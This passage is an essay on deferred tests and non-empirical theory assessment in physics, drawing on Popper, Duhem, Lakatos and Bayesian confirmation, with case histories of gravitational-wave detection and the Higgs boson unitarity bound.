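# Deferred tests in physics and the debate over non-empirical theory assessment

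## What is a deferred test, and how does it differ from no test at all?

A deferred test is a test that a theory allows in principle but that nobody can yet carry out. Albert Einstein derived gravitational waves from his theory of gravity in 1916, and detectors first registered one in 2015. Peter Higgs and others proposed a new particle in 1964, and physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012. String theory, an attempt at a single theory of all forces and particles, has still not been tested after about fifty years. Such long waits have led physicists and philosophers to dispute whether anything short of data can support a theory. A similar question now arises for mathematical theories about superintelligence, meaning AI systems that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, because no such system exists to test them on.

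The dispute makes sense only if one can tell a deferred test from the absence of any test. In *Language, Truth, and Logic*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer (1952) distinguished claims that cannot yet be tested from claims that no observation could test. He could not check that "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon", because no rocket could take him there, but he knew what he would look for if one did. His example of an untestable claim was the philosopher F. H. Bradley's sentence "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Nobody can describe an observation whose result would depend on whether that sentence is true, so a better rocket would not help. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, 23 years after Ayer's first edition, and there are mountains on it.

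Ayer went on to declare sentences like Bradley's meaningless, which few philosophers would now do. The distinction survives without that step.

### Three causes of delay

Sometimes a test is deferred because the instrument for it does not yet exist. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, but the shift is so small that nobody measured one convincingly until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel found one of about a third of an arcsecond. Scientists have not always been candid about such delays. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) recalls in *Science and Pseudoscience* that André-Marie Ampère gave a book on electromagnetism a title promising a theory deduced unequivocally from experiment, then admitted at the end that he had never performed some of the experiments and that nobody had yet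 built the instruments for them.

In other cases the theory is too unfinished to yield a prediction. *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* (2008) treats ancient atomism, like heliocentrism, as an idea that ran centuries ahead of the available tools. This is only half right for atomism, because the Greek atomists gave their atoms no definite size or speed, so no measurement followed from the theory. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown watched tiny particles jiggle in water under an ordinary microscope, but nobody could work out whether atoms were responsible. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far such a particle should drift in a given time if molecules were hitting it, and within a few years Jean Perrin had measured the drift and found that it agreed. Microscopes had been good enough to show the effect for most of a century, but physicists lacked the calculation. The philosopher of physics Richard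 Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, puts string theory in the same position today, since physicists do not yet understand it well enough to derive specific predictions.

The remaining cause is that the prediction concerns something we cannot observe, even in principle. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving some galaxies today will never reach us. Standard cosmology implies that stars in those galaxies continue to burn, but no telescope will ever be able to check this, so the test should not be called deferred.

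A prediction that nobody can test directly may still gain indirect support. *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History* (2012) asks whether a theory that has passed tests on a whole series of predictions can be counted as having passed on the next, untested one. For the distant galaxies, yes seems a sensible answer, because denying it would mean inventing a law that switches stars off at a boundary that depends on our own location. Some cosmologists argue in the same way for other universes, based on quantum mechanics and inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe expanded extremely fast. That argument is weaker, because there is much less evidence for inflation than for the physics of stars. An unreachable prediction deserves more credit when the theory behind it is well tested and when physicists could not drop the prediction without damaging the rest of the theory.

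It is often hard to tell which of these causes applies. According to *A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories* (2010), a prediction already counts as falsifiable if testing it requires only better technology, and nobody can call a theory absolutely unfalsifiable before knowing all the questions it can answer. This protects young theories from hasty dismissal, but the protection is somewhat too strong, because a theory that its proponents never finish would keep it forever.

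### Falsifiability, and where to put the blame

A theory is falsifiable if some conceivable observation would refute it. Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957) traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he was comparing Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it on the spot, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper then imagined one man who drowns a child and another who dies trying to save one. Adler's theory says that both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting the rescue. Freud's theory explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would count against either theory.

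Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by a definite amount, which astronomers could look for during a total eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 had found no bending, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids things, and that the more it forbids the better. He conceded that the instruments of the time could not settle the result with complete assurance, but he held that the theory was still falsifiable because it clearly could be refuted. On this view, a theory is no less scientific because its test comes late. It loses its scientific standing when its followers reinterpret it after each failure, as Popper thought Marx's followers had done to a theory that began with testable predictions.

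Refuting a theory is less straightforward than the eclipse story suggests, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued some years earlier in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, this implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Duhem argued that this refuted only the combination, so physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed an assumption about the forces. The assumptions under test also include a theory of how the instrument works, because nobody can interpret a reading without one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess which organ is ill from symptoms in the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and find the broken wheel.

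The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases that show how little logic helps in deciding whether to blame a theory for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory required, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers protected Newton's theory in the same way, by blaming an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit went unexplained until Einstein. Anyone who defends a theory through a long wait can also blame something other than the theory when a search finally finds nothing, by suggesting that the particle may be heavier than the calculation assumed or the detector less sensitive.

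Lakatos proposed judging a series of such repairs rather than any single one. His unit is the research programme, with a "hard core" that its adherents refuse to give up (for Newton, the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation) and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust as needed. Every programme has known failures; Newton published knowing that his theory could not properly account for the Moon's motion. A programme is progressive if it leads to the discovery of new and unexpected facts, and degenerating if its adherents only patch it to fit known facts. Neptune was a progressive repair. Lakatos's favourite example was Edmond Halley's prediction that a comet would return, which it did in 1758, years after Halley's death. (Lakatos wrongly says that Halley calculated the return "to the minute". Halley gave the year, and Alexis Clairaut's later calculation of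 the comet's closest approach to the Sun was about a month out.) His example of degeneration was Marxists' explanations of the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, which they gave only after the events.

Lakatos thought that a young research programme might need decades and deserved lenient treatment, and that sticking to a degenerating one was not dishonest so long as its record stayed public. He set no time limit on this leniency. His 1970 account, excerpted in *Science as Successful Prediction*, sets two requirements for a new theory that are more useful for understanding deferred tests. The theory should have more empirical content than its predecessor, meaning that it implies things the old one did not, and observation should have corroborated some of that extra content. A theory whose test is still pending can meet the first requirement but not yet the second.

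### Confirmation by degrees

Popper sorted theories into classes. Bayesian confirmation theory, which Dawid describes as the dominant approach in the philosophy of science, works with probabilities instead. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if and only if

P(H given E) > P(H)

that is, if H is more probable once the evidence is in than it was before. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a probability of 20%, and the theory strictly implies a certain signal. She thinks that if the theory is false there is still a 25% chance of seeing the signal. She looks and finds it. Bayes' formula gives the new probability as 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), which is 0.5. Now suppose instead that the signal had a 90% chance of turning up anyway. The same formula yields about 22%. Both results confirm the theory, though only one of them should impress anybody, and the gap between them is what Popper was after when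 he asked for risky predictions.

The same arithmetic applies to Duhem's problem. If the physicist is only 80% sure of the auxiliary assumptions, and the signal cannot appear unless they hold, then failing to find it lowers the theory's probability from 20% to about 6%. If the theory strictly implied the signal, the probability would fall to zero. A test that nobody can run leaves it at 20%. Dawid uses "non-empirical confirmation" for support from evidence that the theory itself could not predict. The phrase met with objections partly because many physicists use "confirmation" to mean proof beyond reasonable doubt.

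Dawid assigns these probabilities to a theory's viability rather than its truth, because physicists know that some of their best theories are not strictly true. The standard model of particle physics, for example, leaves out gravity. A theory is viable in a given regime, meaning a stated range of conditions such as energies up to some limit, if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect there. Newton's mechanics is viable for bridges and cannonballs but not for precise measurements of Mercury's orbit. Nick Huggett (2014), reviewing Dawid's 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, groups phenomena into generations by the technology needed to reach them, so that trusting an untested theory means expecting it to hold only for the next generation. Dawid himself points out that a theory that makes no predictions in a regime is trivially viable there. Agreement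 with the data therefore counts in a theory's favor only where the data could have contradicted it.

### The energy ladder

Particle physicists usually state a regime as an energy, measured in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Physicists also give masses in this unit, using E = mc². Higher-energy collisions can create heavier particles, since a particle's mass cannot exceed the energy available to create it, and can resolve shorter distances.

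| Energy | In electronvolts | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 eV | 1 | A photon of visible light carries 2 to 3 eV |
| 1 MeV | 10^6 | Nuclear reactions; the electron's mass is about 0.5 MeV |
| 1 GeV | 10^9 | The proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV |
| 1 TeV | 10^12 | The Large Hadron Collider at CERN collides protons at up to 13.6 TeV |
| Planck scale | 10^28 (10^19 GeV) | Quantum effects of gravity become strong |

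The Large Hadron Collider reaches energies about thirteen powers of ten above that of visible light, and the Planck scale is almost fifteen powers of ten higher still. The collider's ring is 27 kilometres round, and a ring with the same magnets would have to be roughly two thousand light-years round to reach the Planck scale. So testing a prediction at 20 TeV may take one more machine, but testing one at the Planck scale needs a different idea altogether. *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* expresses the hope that nobody has yet been imaginative enough to foresee the right technology. Perhaps so, but that hope applies equally to every theory with a remote prediction, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

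### Rivals that fit the same data

If a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, she can't have bought six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates underdetermination, which occurs when different theories fit the same data. The standard scientific case is the rivalry between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's. *Underdetermination in Science* recounts that people once thought both could account for all the observed motions of the planets.

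Underdetermination is transient if further evidence could end it, as a look in the shopping bag would in the fruit example. It is permanent if the rival theories agree on every possible observation, because then no test could decide between them. A deferred test is like a look in the bag that nobody can take yet. Physics is harder than the fruit example, where one can list all the combinations. Physicists cannot list all the possible theories, and Duhem held that they can never be sure they have thought of every candidate. Dawid narrows the problem by counting as rivals only theories that experiments within a given regime could tell apart, so theories whose predictions differ only at the Planck scale do not count as rivals below 1 TeV.

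### Pursuing a theory and accepting it

Scientists have to choose what to work on long before the evidence is in. The philosopher Larry Laudan therefore distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means working on it because it looks promising. Enno Fischer explains in *Scientific Promise* (2026) that innovation looks irrational without this distinction. A new theory is nearly always less developed and less tested than the old one, so if scientists worked only on well-supported theories, no new theory would get the work it needs to become well supported.

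Fischer, following the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein, argues that Copernicus's own system was not yet complete, so he was not choosing between two complete systems. He judged that further tinkering was unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that such a judgement about prospects is more than acceptance by a lower standard. If it were only that, scientists would always end up pursuing the best-established theory available. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) quotes Laudan's longer list of attitudes towards a theory, which also includes rejecting it and merely entertaining it.

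Dawid grants that there are good reasons for working on a theory that have nothing to do with its chances of being viable. A young physicist may want a job, or a field may do best to finish the theory it has before looking for others. But he thinks such reasons carry weight only while the alternatives look about equally promising, and that the strongest reason to commit to a theory is a belief that it is probably viable. He adds that fundamental physics exists to produce knowledge, and that when a theory stays untested for longer than a scientific generation, a well-founded estimate of its chances is part of that knowledge.

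A theory's promise is only loosely connected to its probability, because it also depends on the resources the work requires and the value of success. Fischer adds that a theory's promise depends on the promise of the experiments that could test it, so building the instrument can be a way of pursuing the theory. A physicist can rationally spend ten years on a detector for a theory she gives a one in ten chance of being true, without exaggerating that chance.

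## What justified a century of waiting for gravitational waves?

Ninety-nine years passed between Einstein's first paper on gravitational waves, in June 1916, and their first detection, in September 2015. The weakness of the waves explains only part of the delay, because for several decades experts on relativity disagreed about whether the theory predicted them. During the 1980s, observations of two collapsed stars in a tight orbit settled the matter for most physicists, so the builders of the successful detectors already had strong evidence that the waves existed.

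### How weak the waves are

In general relativity, mass and energy curve space and time, and gravity is the effect of that curvature. When heavy bodies swing round each other, the curvature around them keeps changing, and the changes spread outwards at the speed of light as gravitational waves. Cervantes-Cota, Galindo-Uribarri and Smoot (2016), in *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves*, describe what such a wave does to a ring of free particles that it meets face-on. The ring grows longer in one direction and narrower in the direction at right angles to it, and half a cycle later the two directions swap. Physicists state the strength of a wave as its strain,

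h = ΔL / L

where L is the distance between two particles and ΔL is the change in it.

Einstein did not reach the prediction in one step. In February 1916 he wrote to the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild that there were no gravitational waves analogous to light waves, because mass, unlike electric charge, comes with only one sign. By June he had found wave solutions to an approximate version of his equations. In 1918 he corrected some errors and worked out how much energy the waves carry away. His result is called the quadrupole formula, because the power depends on how a source's quadrupole moment changes, which is roughly a measure of how far its mass departs from a spherical arrangement. A star that swells and shrinks evenly emits nothing. For two bodies of masses m1 and m2 that circle each other at a distance a, the formula gives a radiated power of

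P = (32/5) × G^4 × m1^2 × m2^2 × (m1 + m2) / (c^5 × a^5)

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. In metric units c^5 is about 2.4 × 10^42, and it stands in the denominator.

For the Earth orbiting the Sun, P is about 196 watts, the power of two old-fashioned light bulbs, while the Sun emits nearly 4 × 10^26 watts as light. The energy lost to gravitational waves shrinks the Earth's orbit by about a third of a trillionth of a metre a year. That is about 1/300 of the width of a hydrogen atom, too little for astronomers ever to detect.

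The radiated power varies inversely with the fifth power of the distance between the bodies, so halving that distance multiplies the radiated power by 32. A strong source therefore needs very heavy bodies that almost touch. If two black holes of 35 solar masses each orbit 350 kilometres apart, the same formula gives about 3 × 10^49 watts, though it is only roughly accurate at such speeds. After travelling a billion light-years, the waves produce a strain of only about 10^-21 at the Earth. LIGO, the American observatory that made the first detection, sends laser light along two perpendicular arms 4 kilometres long and compares their lengths. A strain of that size changes the difference in length by 4 × 10^-18 metres, about one four-hundredth of the diameter of a proton.

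In 1916, nobody had a laser or knew that pairs of black holes existed. Saulson (2019), in *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection*, points out that Einstein never proposed looking for the waves. But his theory gave a definite figure for their strength, so anyone could work out how sensitive an instrument would have to be.

### Doubts inside the theory

Einstein had derived his formula using an approximation, and in 1936 he decided that the approximation was misleading. He and his assistant Nathan Rosen had looked for an exact solution describing flat-fronted waves and kept finding singularities, places where quantities in the equations become infinite. They concluded that gravitational waves do not exist and sent the manuscript to the *Physical Review*. When the editor forwarded a referee's critical report, Einstein angrily withdrew the paper, complaining that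 he had not authorised anyone to show it to specialists before it was printed.

The referee was right, and Kennefick's *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* traces how the criticism reached Einstein anyway. Howard Percy Robertson, whom historians have since identified as the referee, went through the argument with Einstein's next assistant, Leopold Infeld, and they found a mistake in how it treated the coordinates. Coordinates can break down where nothing physical is wrong, as longitude does at the North Pole. If the waves are described as cylindrical, the infinity moves to the central axis, where it can represent the matter that emits them. Einstein learned of the error just before a lecture in Princeton on the non-existence of gravitational waves, and ended the lecture by telling the audience that he did not know whether they existed. The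 paper published in 1937 reversed the manuscript's conclusion.

Rosen remained unconvinced. At a conference in Bern in 1955 he calculated that the cylindrical waves carried no energy. His result was hard to refute, because general relativity has no unique way of assigning gravitational energy to a point in space. A freely falling observer feels no gravity and can describe the gravitational energy at that point as zero.

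In January 1957 about forty physicists met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and spent a good part of the conference on whether gravitational waves were physically real. Felix Pirani had shown that a passing wave moves neighbouring particles relative to each other, an effect that can be measured whatever coordinates are used. Richard Feynman added a thought experiment in which a wave passes across a rod carrying two beads that can slide with a little friction. The wave moves the beads back and forth, but the forces between the rod's atoms largely hold it to its length, so the beads rub against the rod and both grow warm. The energy for this heat can only have come from the wave. Hermann Bondi, who had been a sceptic, published a version of the argument the same year, and so did Joseph Weber and John Wheeler.

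*Towards detecting gravitational waves* (2021) treats the question of the waves' existence as solved after Chapel Hill. The sticky bead argument showed that waves can deliver energy, but not that two orbiting stars emit waves. Bondi himself pointed out that weights waved about by hand are being pushed, whereas orbiting stars fall freely, and it was not obvious that free fall produces radiation. Calculations of the orbiting pair's energy variously gave a loss, a gain or no change. Ning Hu found a gain in 1947, Infeld and Adrian Scheidegger found no change in 1951, and Smith and Havas again found a gain as late as 1965. By 1970 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and, independently, William Burke and Kip Thorne had recovered Einstein's formula, but several specialists still thought the derivations too loose.

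So the delay had a theoretical cause as well as an instrumental one. If someone had shown in 1955 that a pair of stars was not losing energy, Infeld could have replied that general relativity predicted this result.

### Weber's bars

Weber began designing a detector soon after the Chapel Hill conference. Kennefick finds it remarkable that anyone started when the theory was in such disarray, with no account of likely sources and so no guide to which frequencies to search. Weber's work is a clear case of pursuing an idea well before there was good evidence for it.

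Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder 153 centimetres long and 66 centimetres across, hung from a wire inside a vacuum chamber. A wave of the right frequency should make it vibrate, and crystals around its middle would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Even without a wave, the random motion of the aluminium atoms changed the cylinder's length by about 10^-16 metres. To exclude local disturbances, he set up a second detector near Chicago, about 950 kilometres away, and counted only events that both recorded at once.

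In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, and a year later that many of them seemed to come from the centre of our galaxy. According to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), his events implied a strain of about 10^-16, a hundred thousand times that of the signal LIGO would eventually record. Cervantes-Cota and colleagues report that his rate of events implied that the galaxy was turning 1,000 solar masses into waves every year. Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees calculated that it could lose at most 200 solar masses a year without its stars drifting apart faster than astronomers observed. Charles Misner suggested that the source might beam its waves narrowly in our direction, and so need to emit much less.

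Other groups built bars, some of them cooled to reduce thermal noise. By the mid-1970s bars were running at Bell Labs, IBM, Glasgow, Munich, Frascati, Moscow and Tokyo, and none found a signal. Weber had also mistakenly reported simultaneous events in his bar and one run by a group at Rochester, New York. The two records used different time zones, so the events had happened about four hours apart. By the late 1970s Weber was the only one who still believed in his detections.

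Nobody took the bars' failure to detect waves as evidence against general relativity, and rightly so. For any source astronomers could think of, the quadrupole formula predicted waves far too weak for these bars to detect. A null result was therefore nearly certain whether the theory was true or false, so by Bayes' formula it left the theory's probability almost unchanged. The theory's supporters did not have to invent an excuse afterward, as believers in Vulcan did, because the formula had implied since 1918 that the waves would be weak. A confirmed detection by Weber would have been harder for them to explain.

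The sociologist Harry Collins drew a more sceptical lesson from the episode, which he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but physicists learn the right result only from good detectors, so on his view experiment alone could not end the dispute. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, disputes this account. Collins is right that no rival bar copied Weber's exactly. But the limit on the galaxy's loss of mass came from the motions of stars, not from any bar, and the time-zone mistake was an error whether or not the waves were there.

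### The binary pulsar

In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor, using the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, discovered a pulsar orbiting another star. A pulsar is a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, that sweeps a radio beam past us as it spins. This one, PSR B1913+16, pulses about 17 times a second, as regularly as a good clock. Its companion is also a neutron star, and the two complete an orbit in 7.75 hours. If the quadrupole formula is right, the two stars should lose energy, draw closer and circle faster.

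Timing the pulses provides everything the formula needs. It gives the size, period and shape of the orbit, and it reveals two relativistic effects that do not depend on gravitational waves. The point of closest approach moves round by 4.2 degrees a year (for Mercury the corresponding effect is 43 arcseconds a century), and the pulsar's clock slows by a varying amount as the pulsar moves faster and deeper into its companion's gravity. These two effects determine the two masses, which Weisberg and Huang (2016), in *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, found to be 1.438 and 1.390 times the mass of the Sun. General relativity then predicts, with nothing left to adjust, that the orbital period should shrink by 2.40263 × 10^-12 seconds per second, or about 76 microseconds a year.

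The measured rate of orbital decay was 2.423 × 10^-12. Part of that is only apparent, because the pulsar and the Sun accelerate differently as they move through the galaxy, and removing it leaves 2.398 × 10^-12. The ratio of measurement to prediction is 0.9983 ± 0.0016. The orbital period shortens by only 76 microseconds a year, but the effect accumulates, and after 35 years the stars reach their closest approach nearly a minute earlier than they would in an unchanging orbit.

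Taylor's group announced the first result in 1979, with an accuracy of about 20%. *Relativistic Binary Pulsar B1913+16* reports agreement to within about 0.2% after thirty years of observations. The next analysis gave a ratio of observed to predicted orbital decay of 0.997 ± 0.002, a discrepancy of 1.8 standard deviations, which was too small to refute the prediction but large enough to need checking. The gap later closed, mainly because other astronomers had published better values for the Sun's distance from the centre of the galaxy and its speed around it. This is a small example of Duhem's problem, since the discrepancy came from an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory being tested, and a separate measurement showed this.

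The pulsar could test general relativity only if the quadrupole formula followed from the theory, and in 1976 Jürgen Ehlers, Peter Havas and others still insisted that nobody had properly shown this. The pulsar result prompted a new round of calculations, most of which supported the formula. Kennefick sees a parallel with Collins's regress, since theorists judged a method by whether it gave the right answer but needed the right method to find that answer. The data helped to break the circle, which is slightly worrying because the theorists of the 1980s knew what result they were supposed to get. However, Chandrasekhar, Burke and Thorne had derived the formula before the pulsar's discovery.

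### From the first detection to precise tests

On 14 September 2015 LIGO's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded nearly identical signals about 7 milliseconds apart. That delay fits a wave travelling at the speed of light, which would take at most 10 milliseconds to get from one detector to the other. Marco Drago, a postdoctoral researcher in Hanover, noticed an automatic alert within minutes. LIGO sometimes injects artificial signals to test its staff, so he and a colleague first checked that this was not one. The collaboration then spent months ruling out other causes before it announced the detection of GW150914, named after its date, in February 2016.

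The signal rose from 35 to 250 hertz and reached a peak strain of 1.0 × 10^-21. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, estimated that noise would imitate it less than once in 203,000 years. It matched the waveform predicted for two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses merging into one of 62, with the other three solar masses radiated as gravitational waves. Weber's events could be identified only by statistical argument, whereas this one, according to *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016), was visible in the filtered data without a waveform model.

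The detectors have since improved a great deal, and in January 2025 they recorded GW250114, a signal from the merger of two black holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses. In *GW250114*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) report a signal-to-noise ratio of 80, compared with 26 for the very similar event of 2015. The clear signal let them test predictions about the merged black hole. General relativity implies that mass and spin alone determine every tone at which an uncharged black hole rings before it settles down. They identified two tones, the second at a confidence of 4.1 standard deviations, and found that the second tone's frequency was within about 30% of the predicted value. They could not usefully constrain how fast that tone fades.

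The team also tested a theorem that Stephen Hawking proved in 1971, which underlies the idea that black holes have entropy. It holds that the total area of black-hole horizons, the surfaces from which nothing escapes, cannot decrease. The team estimated the areas before and after the merger from separate stretches of the signal, excluding the loudest part in between. They found that the area had increased, with a significance of 4.4 standard deviations, whereas similar analyses of GW150914 had reached about 2. The 30% limit is much looser than the pulsar's 0.2%, but the pulsar's two stars never come close enough to each other to test gravity at this strength.

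### What could have refuted the prediction before 2015

Before 1974, little justified the wait for gravitational waves. General relativity had passed other tests, including Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, but these involve gravity that barely changes during the measurement. They supported the equations that predict the waves but did not test radiation directly. A more general argument also favoured the waves. If gravity takes time to travel, the effects of a mass's motion must spread outward, as physicists already knew happens with electric charges. That argument applies equally to most rivals of general relativity, so it supported the existence of waves far more than it supported Einstein's formula for their strength.

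The pulsar changed this, because its orbit could have failed to shrink or could have shrunk at the wrong rate. Suppose a physicist in 1974 gave Einstein's formula only a 10% chance of being right, and thought that if it was wrong, the orbit was equally likely to decay at any rate from zero to twice the predicted one. If the formula was wrong, the chance of a measured rate within 0.2% of the prediction would be 1 in 500, so a match that close would raise her confidence in the formula from 10% to about 98%. This calculation somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because some rivals predict nearly the same rate. Scalar-tensor theories, which add a second field to gravity, can come very close to general relativity if that field is weak enough. Weisberg and Huang's result rules out many versions of these theories, and pulsars with white dwarf companions now constrain them more tightly.

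Most of the justified confidence in 2015 therefore came from the pulsar, and the older tests mattered mainly as reasons to take the theory seriously until 1974. The pulsar evidence was still indirect. It showed that the orbit was losing energy at the predicted rate, but nobody had detected the waves themselves.

A failure by LIGO to detect gravitational waves would have been much harder to interpret than a pulsar that contradicted Einstein's theory. LIGO's first version ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing, which surprised few people because it was not expected to be sensitive enough. A 2010 forecast estimated that the improved version would detect between 0.4 and 400 neutron star collisions a year. Several years without a detection at full sensitivity would have counted first against the estimates of how often such stars collide, and only much later against Einstein's theory.

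## How did theory fix where the Higgs boson had to show up?

The theory behind the Higgs boson did not predict the particle's mass, whereas general relativity had predicted the strength of gravitational waves decades before anyone could detect them. But in 1977, three physicists at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, showed that the theory's usual calculations would fail if the Higgs boson were heavier than about 1 TeV. The calculations would also fail at a similar energy if there were no Higgs boson, so something new had to appear by roughly that energy. Physicists call such a proof a no-lose theorem, and this one helped to justify building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

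### What the Higgs boson does

The electroweak theory describes electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay, as two aspects of one interaction. Its equations stay the same under certain changes of description, and this symmetry allows only massless force carriers. The photon, which carries electromagnetism, is massless. But the carriers of the weak force, the W and Z bosons, have masses of about 80 and 91 GeV, which is why the force reaches less than about 1% of the radius of a proton.

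Higgs and others solved the problem in 1964 with a field that has the same non-zero value throughout empty space. The W and Z gain mass by interacting with it, much as a photon inside a superconductor behaves as if it had mass. A massless particle such as the photon can vibrate only at right angles to its motion, but a massive one can also vibrate along it. Three of the field's four components supply this extra "longitudinal" vibration for the W+, the W- and the Z, and the Higgs boson is a ripple in the fourth.

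The masses of the quarks make up at most 2% of the mass of protons and neutrons, and nearly all the rest is the energy that confines the quarks. Quigg (2007), in *Higgs Bosons, Electroweak Symmetry Breaking, and the Physics of the Large Hadron Collider*, therefore calls the common claim that the Higgs boson explains the origin of all mass "deeply incorrect". Without the Higgs field, though, electrons would have no mass, atoms would be infinitely large, and there would be no chemistry.

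In this theory the mass of the Higgs boson is

M_H = v × √(2λ)

where v is the value of the field in empty space and λ is the strength with which the field interacts with itself. Physicists could work out from the rates of weak decays that v is 246 GeV, but they had no measurement of λ. Lee, Quigg and Thacker (1977), in *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies*, described the Higgs mass as the only parameter of the theory that experiments did not constrain at all. Theoretical arguments at the time suggested only that it was above about 4 GeV. A year earlier John Ellis, Mary K. Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos had published a study of how the particle might turn up, which ended with an apology to experimentalists for "having no idea what is the mass of the Higgs boson". They added that they did not want to encourage big searches for it. The apology was partly a joke, but Ellis (2022), in *Higgs10*,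 recalls that senior physicists of the day took a rather jaundiced view of the whole idea.

### The earlier theorem for Fermi's theory

The 1977 argument had a simpler forerunner. In quantum mechanics, the probability of each outcome of a collision comes from squaring the size of a number called its amplitude. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to one, a requirement called unitarity.

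In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay in which four particles interact at a single point. The strength of this interaction is set by a constant, G_F, which physicists now measure as 1.166 × 10^-5 per GeV squared. The theory agreed very well with measurements of beta decay, but those involve energies of only a few MeV. The amplitude, which determines the probability of the interaction, is a pure number, and G_F has units of one over energy squared. So at high energy the amplitude must be roughly G_F × E², where E is the energy of the collision. Above some energy, this formula gives probabilities greater than one.

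Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, sets the limit at an amplitude of 16π², which the formula reaches at an energy of about 4πv, or 3 TeV. Physicists calculate such collisions by treating the force as a small disturbance to freely moving particles and adding ever smaller corrections. Near 3 TeV the corrections stop being small, and there is no other way to get an answer from Fermi's theory. The threshold is not sharp, and Lee and colleagues put the start of the problem at about 300 GeV, a tenth of Wulzer's figure, because they asked when the force would become strong rather than when the calculation would become useless.

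The W boson removes the trouble. If the particles exchange a W instead of meeting at a point, the constant G_F gives way to a quantity proportional to

1 / (E² - M_W²)

where M_W is the mass of the W. At low energies E hardly matters and the strength is constant, as Fermi had assumed. At high energies the strength falls as 1/E², which cancels the growth. In 1983 experimenters at CERN found the W at 80 GeV, nearly forty times below the 3 TeV limit. They already had a fairly precise estimate of its mass, but it came from the electroweak theory and experiments with neutrinos. The no-lose theorem guaranteed only that Fermi's theory would give way to something. Wulzer argues that if the W had not been there, physicists would certainly have gone on to build more powerful colliders.

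### What happens when two W bosons collide

Giving the force a massive carrier creates a similar problem. Raychaudhuri (2023), in *The Higgs Boson and Its Physics*, shows that the simple formula above omits a second part of the W's contribution, which comes from its mass and can bring back the growth with energy. The electroweak symmetry removes that growth when light particles such as electrons and neutrinos collide, but not all of it when W bosons collide.

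When a W+ and a W-, both vibrating longitudinally, collide head-on, they can scatter into another such pair. Each of the four W bosons contributes a factor of about E/M_W to the amplitude, so individual contributions grow as E⁴, where E is the energy. The W bosons can exchange a photon, exchange a Z, or interact directly at a point, and the symmetry fixes the strengths of these processes so that the E⁴ parts cancel exactly. Without a Higgs boson, a part that grows as E² remains.

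To compare it with the unitarity limit, physicists split the amplitude according to the angular momentum of the collision. The part with no angular momentum, written a_0, causes the trouble. A pair of W bosons can also turn into a pair of Z bosons, and the combination of the two kinds of pair that interacts most strongly has

a_0 = E² / (16πv²)

Unitarity requires that the size of a_0 never exceed 1, and that its real part never exceed 1/2. This first approximation is a real number, so the stricter limit gives

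E ≤ √(8π) × v = 5.01 × 246 GeV ≈ 1.2 TeV

which is the figure that Kanemura and Nagai (2021), in *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem*, give for a theory with no Higgs boson.

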